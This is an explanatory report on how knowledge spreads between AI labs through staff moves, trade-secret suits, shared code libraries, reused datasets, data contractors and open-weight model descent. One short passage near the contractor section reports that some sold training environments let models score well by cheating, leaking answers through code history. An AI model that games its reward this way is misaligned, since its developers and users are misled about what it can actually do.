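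A spin-out takes knowledge out of a lab without immediately giving it to an existing competitor. The founders know how to train a large model, but they also need the chips, and many spin-outs will never train a frontier model. The main exception is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which now competes with OpenAI for the lead. A count of moves between established labs would have missed the industry's most important transfer of people, because Anthropic was new in 2021.

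Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune that the reasons for the departures included large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers leave over safety policy, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that DeepMind's position worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules. If the rules did drive people away, DeepMind kept some papers from its rivals but lost some of the researchers who wrote them to those rivals. The evidence that the rules caused departures is mainly the timing, and the large cash offers came in the same years.

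### Concentration and turnover

Knowledge that travels with people will spread unevenly if a few firms do most of the hiring. Li and colleagues measured how concentrated hiring was among listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of recipients took in 55.8 percent of the people who moved from AI jobs in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022, still below their share of about 83 percent for all other jobs throughout the period.

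Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly a firm's past hiring attracts new hires. In their model, a firm that has already made k hires attracts new ones in proportion to k^α. If α is 1, a firm with ten times as many past hires gets ten times as many new ones. For AI jobs in the United States, α was 1.046, so that firm would get about eleven times as many. For AI jobs in Southeast Asia, α was 1.239, so it would get about seventeen times as many. For other jobs, α was slightly below 1 in all three regions.

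This looks like a recipe for permanent leaders, but the leaders changed. Li and colleagues scored firms by PageRank, which is high for a firm that hires from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth the core. They then calculated how much of each year's core was still there a year later:

| Region | AI jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
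| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

Some of the difference may be noise. Job moves by AI staff are much rarer than other job moves, so a handful of hires can move a middling firm into or out of the core. The sample also covers far more than frontier AI developers. The ten most central American firms in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors as well as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The results are therefore evidence that a lead in hiring AI staff was hard to hold in the decade before ChatGPT, but only indirect evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind today.

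### Does hiring bring knowledge with it?

A company can hire people and learn little from them. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million. That October, it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites both facts as a reason to measure what companies gain from AI hires instead of assuming it.

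For each of 3,502 public American companies, they calculated an AI pool:

AI pool = Σ_j p_j a_j

The sum runs over the firms from which the company has hired AI workers. Here p_j is the share of those workers who came from firm j, and a_j is the share of firm j's employees who work on AI. A company that hired three AI workers from a firm where 10 percent of employees work on AI, and one from a firm where 2 percent do, has an AI pool of 8 percent. The measure resembles Griliches's spillover pool but uses hiring instead of overlapping patents to measure how close firms are. Unlike patent overlap, hiring has a direction, from the firm the workers left to the firm they joined.

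Wang and colleagues then found that companies with a larger AI pool sold slightly more, given the same materials, capital and staff. The estimated elasticity was about 0.5 percent, meaning that a company with twice the pool sold about 0.35 percent more. Earlier studies had estimated 2 to 3 percent for ordinary information technology (IT). Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times larger than IT spillovers relative to the number of people involved, because AI workers made up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce and IT workers about 2 percent.

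Companies that hire from AI-intensive firms might have sold more anyway, because successful companies attract such people. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect whom a company can hire but should have little other effect on its sales. The estimate stayed positive and grew, but they relied only on its sign.

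They also found that the benefit came mainly from people who had worked at "flat" firms, meaning those with few layers of management. But they measured flatness by dividing a firm's employees by its number of levels, and they counted at most twelve levels. A corporation with 60,000 employees and twelve levels scores 5,000, so it counts as much flatter than a start-up with 60 employees and four levels, which scores 15. The finding may just mean that people from large companies are useful hires.

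Most companies in this study use AI but don't train frontier models, so its numbers can't be applied to the labs. The study does support the general idea that knowledge moves with people, as does older research. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt that firms that hire IT workers from IT-intensive employers gain 20 to 30 percent as much as those employers gain from their own investment.

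Management researchers call this learning by hiring. Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied it in 2003 using the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to build on a hire's earlier work when the hire's expertise was distant from its own, when the hire worked outside its core technology, and when it relied less on its own past research. If that holds for AI, a lab learns more from hiring a rival's expert in an area it has neglected than in one where it is already strong. Frontier labs do similar work, so the new employer would learn less from a typical move between them.

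Knowledge can also stop being useful at a new employer. The medical-device inventor in Fadeev's study may have stopped citing a patent after changing jobs because the new employer lacked the secret part of the technology or the right to use it.

### How much insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders ask what an outsider is missing. Buck works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and is well connected at the labs. He guesses that access to one lab's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing everything semi-public about AI, including rumours, 2.5 months early. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

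Buck thinks insiders' most valuable knowledge is about how labs train models to behave safely and how the labs work as organizations. He ranks early knowledge of what new models can do second. OpenAI, for example, finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but competition has since forced labs to release models faster. He ranks knowledge of algorithms and architecture last. He doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind even though their makers have less compute and worse data.

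He lists three exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI knew for some time that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. It also kept quiet about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason in text before answering. The method existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1, its first model trained this way, ten months later. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other labs already knew.

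The 2.5 months are a guess about what helps someone make AI safe, and a rival lab wants different things. Buck dismisses secret data mixtures as unimportant for his purposes, but a lab trying to match a competitor's model might value them more than anything else. He also grants that many open-weight models were probably trained partly on the outputs of closed ones. If so, their performance makes their developers' methods look better than they are. His argument is good evidence that few secrets change our basic understanding of how frontier models work, but weak evidence that a rival would gain little from the many small details behind a training run.

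Tacit knowledge matters most for those details. A paper usually describes the method that worked, but the people who developed it also remember what failed. Suppose a lab has 20 plausible recipes for its next model, and testing each one takes 2 percent of the compute needed for the final training run, or 40 percent for all of them. A new employee who has seen 15 of them fail elsewhere can rule those out, saving 30 percent of the final run's compute, and may do so without bringing any documents or fully describing any method. OpenAI's discovery about the limits of reinforcement learning was knowledge of this kind.

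No one has measured how common such savings are. Tacit knowledge may also belong more to a group than to any one member, which could explain why researchers so often move together, as the AlphaFold researchers and the founders of Discovery Loop did.

Some knowledge spreads between labs without anyone changing jobs. Buck says he often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important commercial secrets. Two labs that never hire from each other may therefore still know a good deal about each other's work, and a count of job changes would not include this knowledge.

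### Non-competes and pay

A lab can try to use contracts to slow the loss of knowledge when researchers leave. Google DeepMind reportedly makes some of its AI researchers wait six to twelve months before joining a rival, and pays their normal salary during the wait. This delays spillover but doesn't prevent it. If private information gives a lab only a few months' head start, what a researcher knows about its latest work will be mostly out of date after a year away. General skill and judgement last longer, and so does knowledge of what failed, until the methods change.

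California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bans non-compete agreements. Wang and colleagues cite research by Bruce Fallick and others that links the ban to frequent job changes in the state's technology industry and to the rise of Silicon Valley. The law raises the spillover share for every lab in the state. It also lets a new lab hire quickly from its competitors, as Anthropic did.

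Reuters reported that OpenAI offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional shares worth $20 million or more, to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Such offers are a rough sign of what labs believe a researcher is worth, but they combine the value of the person's future work, the value of what they know, and the harm to the lab if a rival gets either.

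### Trade-secret suits

California's ban on noncompete agreements doesn't allow anyone to take files or reveal trade secrets, and companies increasingly sue over both. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the increase in lawsuits to fierce competition for engineers and the weak protection that other intellectual-property law gives AI technology.

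The main case between AI developers began in August 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, who had been one of its first engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Li had admitted in writing to taking secrets about the Grok chatbot. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs there.

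Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). In June she dismissed xAI's revised complaint for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation during recruitment (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

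*OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July xAI gave notice of an appeal and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. Unless the appeal succeeds, a lab that wants to sue its rival will need evidence of what the rival itself did, and a cluster of departures won't be enough. The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI learned anything from the eight people it hired.

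The largest current case is about devices. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, alleging that they used its secrets to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware. Apple says that Tan asked job candidates to bring Apple components to interviews, and that Liu kept a work laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files (Shultz, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2026). Both men and OpenAI deny wrongdoing. In October, after the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, OpenAI volunteered not to use the disputed information while the case continues (AppleInsider, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*, 2026).

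OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November, accusing it of rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI and left with confidential documents about its hardware plans. Apple denies using the documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes, the dispute does not centre on AI model development, so those 400 moves are weak evidence of how model-building knowledge spreads.

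A suit about models would be harder to win. An engineer can take apart a device and look for a copied component, but a trained model is a very large set of numbers, and an engineer can't tell from them whose idea shaped the training. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that xAI would have faced this problem if its case had survived, because it would have had to show that a particular stolen file or method affected something inside a frontier model. A company can use download logs and emails to show that an employee took a file, but not that the employee remembered which experiments had failed.

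## Shared code and reused datasets

Much of the software that trains and runs large models is free to download, and engineers from competing companies maintain it together. Some training data is free too, and labs buy other data from contractors that also serve their rivals. Outsiders can see very little of the data, but they can follow public code more closely than any other channel between labs, because its developers record every change and who made it.

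### Which projects depend on which libraries

A library is code that other programs can use. Most projects list the libraries they need in a file so a computer can install them automatically. A researcher can collect these files and draw a dependency graph, with an arrow from each project to every library on its list. Counting the arrows that point to a library gives its number of direct dependents. Tracing the arrows further back adds indirect dependents, which matter because many programmers never list the lowest layers of software they rely on.

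*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) lists the software behind a set of experiments with vLLM, a library that runs trained models for many users at once. The main entries come from very different places:

| Software | Purpose | Where it began | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Runs trained models | University of California, Berkeley | Open |
| PyTorch | Builds and trains networks | Meta | Open |
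| FlashAttention-3 | Speeds up one step of the transformer | Stanford (first version) | Open |
| Triton | Language for writing fast chip code | Harvard, then OpenAI | Open |
| CUDA Toolkit | Runs programs on Nvidia chips | Nvidia | Proprietary |

A company that installs vLLM runs code from Meta and OpenAI, even if it has no dealings with either. The open licences let the company change the code and keep its changes private.

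*Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) sorted by topic the public projects that use vLLM or one of four similar libraries. Among reinforcement-learning frameworks, 60 used vLLM, 44 used its competitor SGLang, and only 2 used Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. This kind of software began as a way to serve customers, but developers now also use it in training, because a model has to write a great many answers before it can learn from their scores.

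Dependency counts provide little information about frontier labs in particular. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counted 5.58 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025, and a dependency count gives a student's abandoned homework the same weight as a large company's product. A popular library also may not save its users much work. If vLLM disappeared, many projects could switch to SGLang within weeks, so vLLM benefits them only to the extent that it is better than SGLang.

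Common libraries also make other leaks more useful, as Hanson said of shared standards. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) reports that many reinforcement-learning libraries moved from Google's TensorFlow to PyTorch. When a researcher publishes a method as PyTorch code, most other groups can now use it without rewriting it. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX, another of its own frameworks, so its engineers usually have to translate such code.

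### Who writes the libraries

A contributor graph connects organizations to the projects their employees work on. Each commit, or saved change to the code, includes a name, an email address and a date. A company email address identifies the employer. Many programmers use private addresses, though, and then the researcher has to find out where the person worked on that date.

Counts of contributing organizations also need a rule for subsidiaries. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) classifies the organization named rather than its parent. Under that rule, Google and Google DeepMind would count as two contributors, so a library they both work on would look more widely shared than if they were counted as one.

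Meta released PyTorch in 2016, according to The Decoder. In 2022 it handed the project to a new foundation, and AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the governing board, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). The board now also includes Huawei, which the American government has tried for years to cut off from advanced chips. OpenAI, which Meta did not list as a board member in 2022, adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in 2020. Developers made 4,415 commits to PyTorch in the second quarter of 2026, by the PyTorch Foundation's count.

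vLLM began in Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab. In June 2026 its developers merged 1,918 commits, or 64 a day, as vLLM (2026) reported. Amazon and LinkedIn have both described using it in their products. The release notes for vLLM version 0.27.0 credit 242 people, 64 of them new. That release added support for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and for running it with DeepGEMM, a library DeepSeek wrote to speed up the multiplication of large tables of numbers.

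A list of board members doesn't reveal who writes the code. One measure that does is the effective number of contributing organizations:

N = 1 / Σ_i s_i²

The effective number of contributing organizations is N = 1/Σ s_i², where s_i is organization i's share of commits. If ten organizations contribute equally, N is 10. Suppose a hypothetical library receives 1,000 commits in a year: 500 from Alder, 200 from Birch, 100 from Cedar and 10 from each of twenty others. The squared shares add up to 0.302, so N is about 3.3, which means the commits from these 23 organizations are as concentrated as if about 3.3 organizations had contributed equally.

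The next year, Alder assigns AI agents to fix small faults, and its commits rise to 2,500 while everyone else's stay the same. N falls to 1.4, although nobody has contributed less. Each commit counts equally, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or adds a new training method. A low N can mean that one company gives the others most of the library, or only that it splits its work into many small commits.

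Contributors have reasons to give code away. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which examined 14 open language-model projects, found that academic groups often adapt a framework for their own work and then send the improvements back. A company that sends its changes back no longer has to refit them to every new version of the framework.

### The spread of FlashAttention

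Attention is the step in which a transformer compares each word of a passage with the others. Programs used to write the whole table of comparisons to the chip's main memory and read it back, so the chip spent much of its time waiting. In May 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released FlashAttention, which works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in a much faster memory inside the chip. It keeps running totals, so it gets the same result without storing the whole table.

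In its developers' tests, FlashAttention trained a small GPT-2 model about three times as fast as Hugging Face's code, but only 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's. A lab therefore gained less if its own code was already good. FlashAttention lets a chip do more arithmetic operations per hour but doesn't reduce the number needed, so estimates of algorithmic progress that compare performance with training compute miss the gain.

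PyTorch's developers built FlashAttention into PyTorch 2.0 in March 2023, ten months after FlashAttention's release. Anyone who then called PyTorch's standard attention function on a suitable chip could get the speedup without having heard of the method. The vLLM developers keep their own copy, which appears in Good First Issue's *vllm-project repositories*. The July 2024 paper on FlashAttention's third version had authors from Meta, Nvidia, Princeton, Georgia Tech and two smaller companies. By then Dao had moved to Princeton and the start-up Together AI.

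This history could also start earlier. Nvidia engineers published the running-totals trick in 2018, and two Google researchers described a way to compute exact attention with far less memory in December 2021. FlashAttention's main addition was to organize the calculation around the chip's fast memory. A researcher who starts the history at Stanford will credit a university with an advance that companies had partly made and published.

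### What public repositories leave out

DeepSeek said in April 2025 that its internal system for running models was based on a copy of vLLM more than a year old. Its engineers had changed that copy so much that they decided not to release the whole system and offered to share separate pieces instead. A public dependency graph would have shown no link between DeepSeek and vLLM, and the contributor graph would not have included the changes that stayed inside DeepSeek.

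Such copies, called private forks, are common enough to worry the people who run shared projects. In OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, the PyTorch Foundation's director says an earlier project, OpenStack, fragmented through extensions and optimizations that "didn't reconnect upstream", and warns that the same fragmentation would build up faster in PyTorch.

Much training code never appears in public. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system that Meta built on PyTorch for its own models. With a model of 405 billion parameters, it ran up to 10.7 times as fast as a system with an older, openly available design. The paper's acknowledgements list 30 members of the Llama team who kept adding to the system. Rivals can read the paper and build on PyTorch too, but they can't download the team's additions.

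AI agents now write much of the code inside frontier labs, and outsiders cannot see it. *VibeTensor* (2026) describes a complete deep-learning software stack that agents generated. If agents make such software easy to write, a lab may build a private version instead of improving a shared one, and less of its work will be public. But agents also make it easier to rebuild a method from a rival's paper or translate it from JAX to PyTorch. Researchers can't tell from public commits which effect is larger, partly because an employee who submits an agent's code often appears as its author.

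### Datasets that many developers use

In 2021 Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster published *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. In most research areas, they came to rely on fewer datasets. Across the whole field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses by June 2021. These were mainly benchmark datasets, which gave labs a common way to compare methods but are a tiny part of the data used to train language models today.

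Studies of dataset reuse usually rely on papers that name or cite a dataset, and averages can mislead. *LAND* (2026) examined datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates nerve cells. The median paper cited only one dataset, even though papers cited about 14 for every new one released, a ratio that suggests heavy reuse.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has audited newer training data. In 2023 it traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 percent of them. In 2024 it checked 14,000 websites whose text appears in three widely used web collections. It found that in a single year, the owners of more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, one of those collections, had closed their sites to AI crawlers. A new lab that respects those restrictions can't collect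 fresh copies of pages an older lab already has.

Most web collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public web archive. In 2020, OpenAI drew 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix from filtered Common Crawl text. Hugging Face's FineWeb, released in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The Allen Institute for AI took about 95 percent of the main training text for its open model OLMo 2 from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered version of Common Crawl published by a large group of universities and companies.

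Everyone can download the same archive, but labs can differ in what they choose to keep from it. In "DataComp-LM", a model trained on carefully filtered data scored 6.6 points higher on a standard knowledge test than the previous best model trained on public data, with 40 percent less training compute. The researchers published their filter, so rivals could use it at once, but a frontier lab that finds a better filter has no obligation to publish it.

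Stanford HAI describes a later open model, OLMo 3.1, as comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful data selection. The comparison seems generous, because on the mathematics exam charted beside it, OLMo 3 scored 78.1 percent while the other models scored between 91 and 96.

Developers also reuse data for later stages of training. *Mimir* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the data used to train one small open model. Ten of its 161 datasets supplied 66.5 percent of the tokens. Nvidia's datasets supplied 12.8 billion tokens and the Allen Institute's Dolci collection supplied 5.7 billion, together about a quarter of the total. The exact proportions depend on how the developers count repetition, since they used one Danish collection of 2.1 billion tokens four times.

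### Estimating overlap

Suppose Birch trains on 10 billion web pages and Cedar on 4 billion, and 3 billion pages are in both sets. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the pages they share by all the different pages in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Birch and Cedar share 3 / 11, or about 27 percent, of their combined pages. For spillovers, it is often more useful to know how much of one set is also in the other. Birch has 75 percent of Cedar's pages, while Cedar has 30 percent of Birch's.

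Two labs can estimate the Jaccard index of their datasets without comparing billions of pages one by one. A hash function turns each page into a number that looks random but is always the same for that page. If both labs apply the same function to all their pages and keep only the lowest number, the probability that their two numbers match equals the Jaccard index. With 400 different functions, the share that match estimates the index to within about 2 percentage points. If the labs clean pages differently, the same article will get different numbers, so researchers often compare short runs of words instead of whole pages.

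Each lab would only have to publish 400 numbers for this, but if a lab publishes nothing, it can't work, and outsiders can only test the finished model. For example, they can check whether it predicts a passage better than similar text that can't have been in its training data. Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such tests in 2024 on models whose training data was public, and most did barely better than guessing. Most passages had appeared in training only once or a few times, and much of the text that wasn't in the training data closely resembled text that was.

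Even a reliable test of whether a model was trained on a particular text would not show how the lab got it. If Alder's and Birch's models were both trained on the same medical textbook, each lab may have scanned it separately, or both may have bought it from the same company.

### Contractors that serve several labs

Labs pay contractors for data that isn't on the web. Doctors, lawyers and programmers write problems, grade a model's answers and describe what a good answer needs. Contractors also build reinforcement-learning environments, which give a model tasks in a simulated workplace and score its performance.

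One of the largest, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent of that came from companies that build foundation models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab.

Labs that share a supplier don't necessarily get the same data. A contract can stop a contractor from reselling a client's files, but it can't easily stop the contractor from learning which tasks improve a model. Suppose Alder pays $3 million for a set of spreadsheet tasks, and a third of that goes on designs that fail. The contractor then uses the design that worked to make a different set for Cedar and charges $2 million. The spillover is the $1 million Cedar saves because Alder already paid to find out how to make the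 tasks, even though Cedar never saw Alder's files.

Labs worry that their plans and methods will leak through shared data contractors. In 2025 Meta invested in Scale AI, then the best-known contractor, and hired its chief executive. Google planned to leave Scale because rival labs feared such leaks, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Many other labs also stopped working with Scale, TechCrunch reported in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. These labs had been willing to share a supplier with Meta until Meta owned part of it.

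Hackers can also steal several labs' data by breaching one contractor they share. In March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the group allegedly asked $1 million for the data, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor paid its experts each day. It isn't clear how much of the stolen material was training data. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the hack had exposed how labs develop their models. Mercor went on to buy Deeptune, another training start-up, that July (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

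American contractors also supply Chinese labs. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that American policymakers have restricted chips while ignoring these sales. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarizes the main investigations, by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk named nine contractors with links to Chinese labs and said contractors may adapt or reuse environments. Forbes described standard datasets that several buyers can purchase and reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

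That estimate is weak because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. In December 2026 Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, on the Russian business site RB.RU. At Mercor's early 2026 revenue pace, that would be at most $12 million a year, about a fortieth of the $500 million. If both figures are right, nearly all the money goes to other contractors. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

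China also has data contractors. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user working through a task. Some buyers reportedly pay extra for exclusive rights, which suggests that sellers can otherwise sell the same data again. One start-up, UniPat, was reportedly seeking a valuation of $2.5 billion within a year of its founding. Its founder had worked on model training and data preparation for Alibaba's Qwen, so UniPat's customers may also be buying some of what Alibaba learned.

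The best figure for the effect of purchased data comes from Mercor, which sells it. EconoTimes reports that Mercor trained one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. On a separate set of 480 problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16 to 27 percent. Mercor has an interest in a good result, and the gain may be smaller on work less like its own tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis said it believed that training environments from the contractor Surge AI played a major part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If so, some of the progress that outsiders credit to those two labs came from a supplier.

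Faults can spread the same way. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, warn that Chinese contractors are selling labs unreliable environments in which a model can score well by cheating. Two thirds of Xiaomi's own publicly released environments leaked information through the record of past code changes. Any developer that trains on them without fixing the leak may teach its model to look for the answer in that record.

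## Descent of open-weight models and training on rivals' outputs

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the combined result of its compute, methods and data. If it keeps the weights private, rivals can still train on the model's answers. Public records document much of the copying of weights, but most of the evidence of training on answers comes from the companies that say rivals copied them.

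### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent and how they changed it. They may have fine-tuned the parent (trained it further on new data), quantized it (stored its parameters as less precise numbers to save memory), trained an adapter (a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the unchanged model), or merged the weights of several models. Researchers can use these tags to draw an arrow from each parent to each of its children. If merges are excluded, every model has at most one parent, so the arrows form family trees.

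*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 models in five generations. Granite has eighteen direct children, but thirteen are quantized copies, which add no capabilities. Only two of the other five have descendants of their own. The size of a tree is therefore better evidence of how many people use a model than of how many improve it.

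Model family trees depend on what uploaders declare, and uploaders write less with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that documents it, is on average about twice as long as its child's. The licence also changed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, often from a company's restrictive licence to a permissive one, which may break the parent's terms. An uploader who ignores those terms has a reason not to name the parent.

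Two models with the same parent usually have tags more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Looking for the model with the most similar tags would therefore often fail to find a missing parent, because the closest match is likely to be a sibling.

### Shares by country and company

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers weekly Hugging Face downloads of about 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Four annotators also read model pages by hand to record details that the site doesn't supply in a standard form, such as whether a model's makers started from another model. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives the study's breakdown of downloads of popular new models:

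| Origin | Downloads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.7 billion | 44.2% |
| United States | 1.7 billion | 27.9% |
| Individual users | 851 million | 13.9% |
| International or online groups | 439 million | 7.2% |
| United Kingdom | 167 million | 2.7% |
| Germany | 145 million | 2.4% |

Downloads are a poor measure of what rivals learn. A company's automated system may download the same small model thousands of times, while a lab that wants to study a large one needs only one copy. The breakdown also counts each download under whoever uploaded the model, even if most of the model's ability came from an earlier one. In the study, 21 percent of downloads went to fine-tuned models, 16 percent to models whose makers had continued the original training on more general text, and 4 percent to quantized copies. If Birch's model has 100 downloads and versions that other people made from it have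 300, a count by uploader gives Birch 100, although all 400 downloads depend on Birch's weights.

Counting derivatives avoids part of this problem. Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026) combined downloads with the number of derived models, the share of use on services that run open models, and performance. It covered about 1,500 important language models, selected by hand, and left out categories that would distort the rankings, such as models that only turn text into numbers for search engines. Chinese models overtook Western ones in the summer of 2025 and have since extended their lead. Much of that lead comes from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose share of new fine-tunes and adaptations rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to the report's figures quoted in Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the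 state of open models*, an earlier update of the same data, describes Qwen as replacing Meta's Llama in 2025 as the default choice for many tasks.

Lambert runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models, and a large Chinese lead supports its argument. But China also leads in the separate count in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The 69 percent figure is harder to interpret. Alibaba releases Qwen models in many sizes, some small enough for a student to fine-tune on one chip, so many of the derivatives may be minor experiments. It shows that Alibaba's work reaches very many developers, few of whom compete at the frontier.

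### Testing for undeclared descent

If a developer hides which model it fine-tuned, outsiders who have the weights of both models can compare them. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the 500th unit of one model to resemble the 500th unit of a model trained separately. Fine-tuning keeps the order and changes most of the values only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's units should still resemble the units in the same positions in the original.

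This leads to a simple statistical test. A researcher measures how similar the units in matching positions are, then shuffles one model's units many times and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. The probability of a match this good between unrelated models is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of shuffles and k is how many of them gave at least as much similarity as the original order. If none of 999 shuffles does, p is 0.001. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford applied tests based on this idea to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. A developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units before release, so they also designed a version that first works out which units correspond.

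The test shows that two models are related but not which came first. Release dates usually show the order. Laufer and colleagues cite another clue from Sclocchi and others, who found that models higher up a family tree tend to have parameters of greater magnitude.

Cruder comparisons can prompt disputes about a model's descent without settling them. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the values of certain parameters varied in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied that it had continued the training of another company's model. The method reduces a layer with millions of parameters to a few numbers, and two models of similar depth might show similar patterns across their layers even if neither was derived from the other. The correlation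 therefore means little unless we know how high unrelated models score.

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a closed lab's models, so they compare outputs instead. One method, called slop forensics, looks for words and phrases that a model uses far more often than people do. Suppose a phrase appears 5 times in a million words of human writing, but 60 times in Alder's output and 55 times in Cedar's. If the two models share hundreds of such phrases, one may have learned from the other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that family trees of models based on such comparisons seem to show DeepSeek switching from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini.

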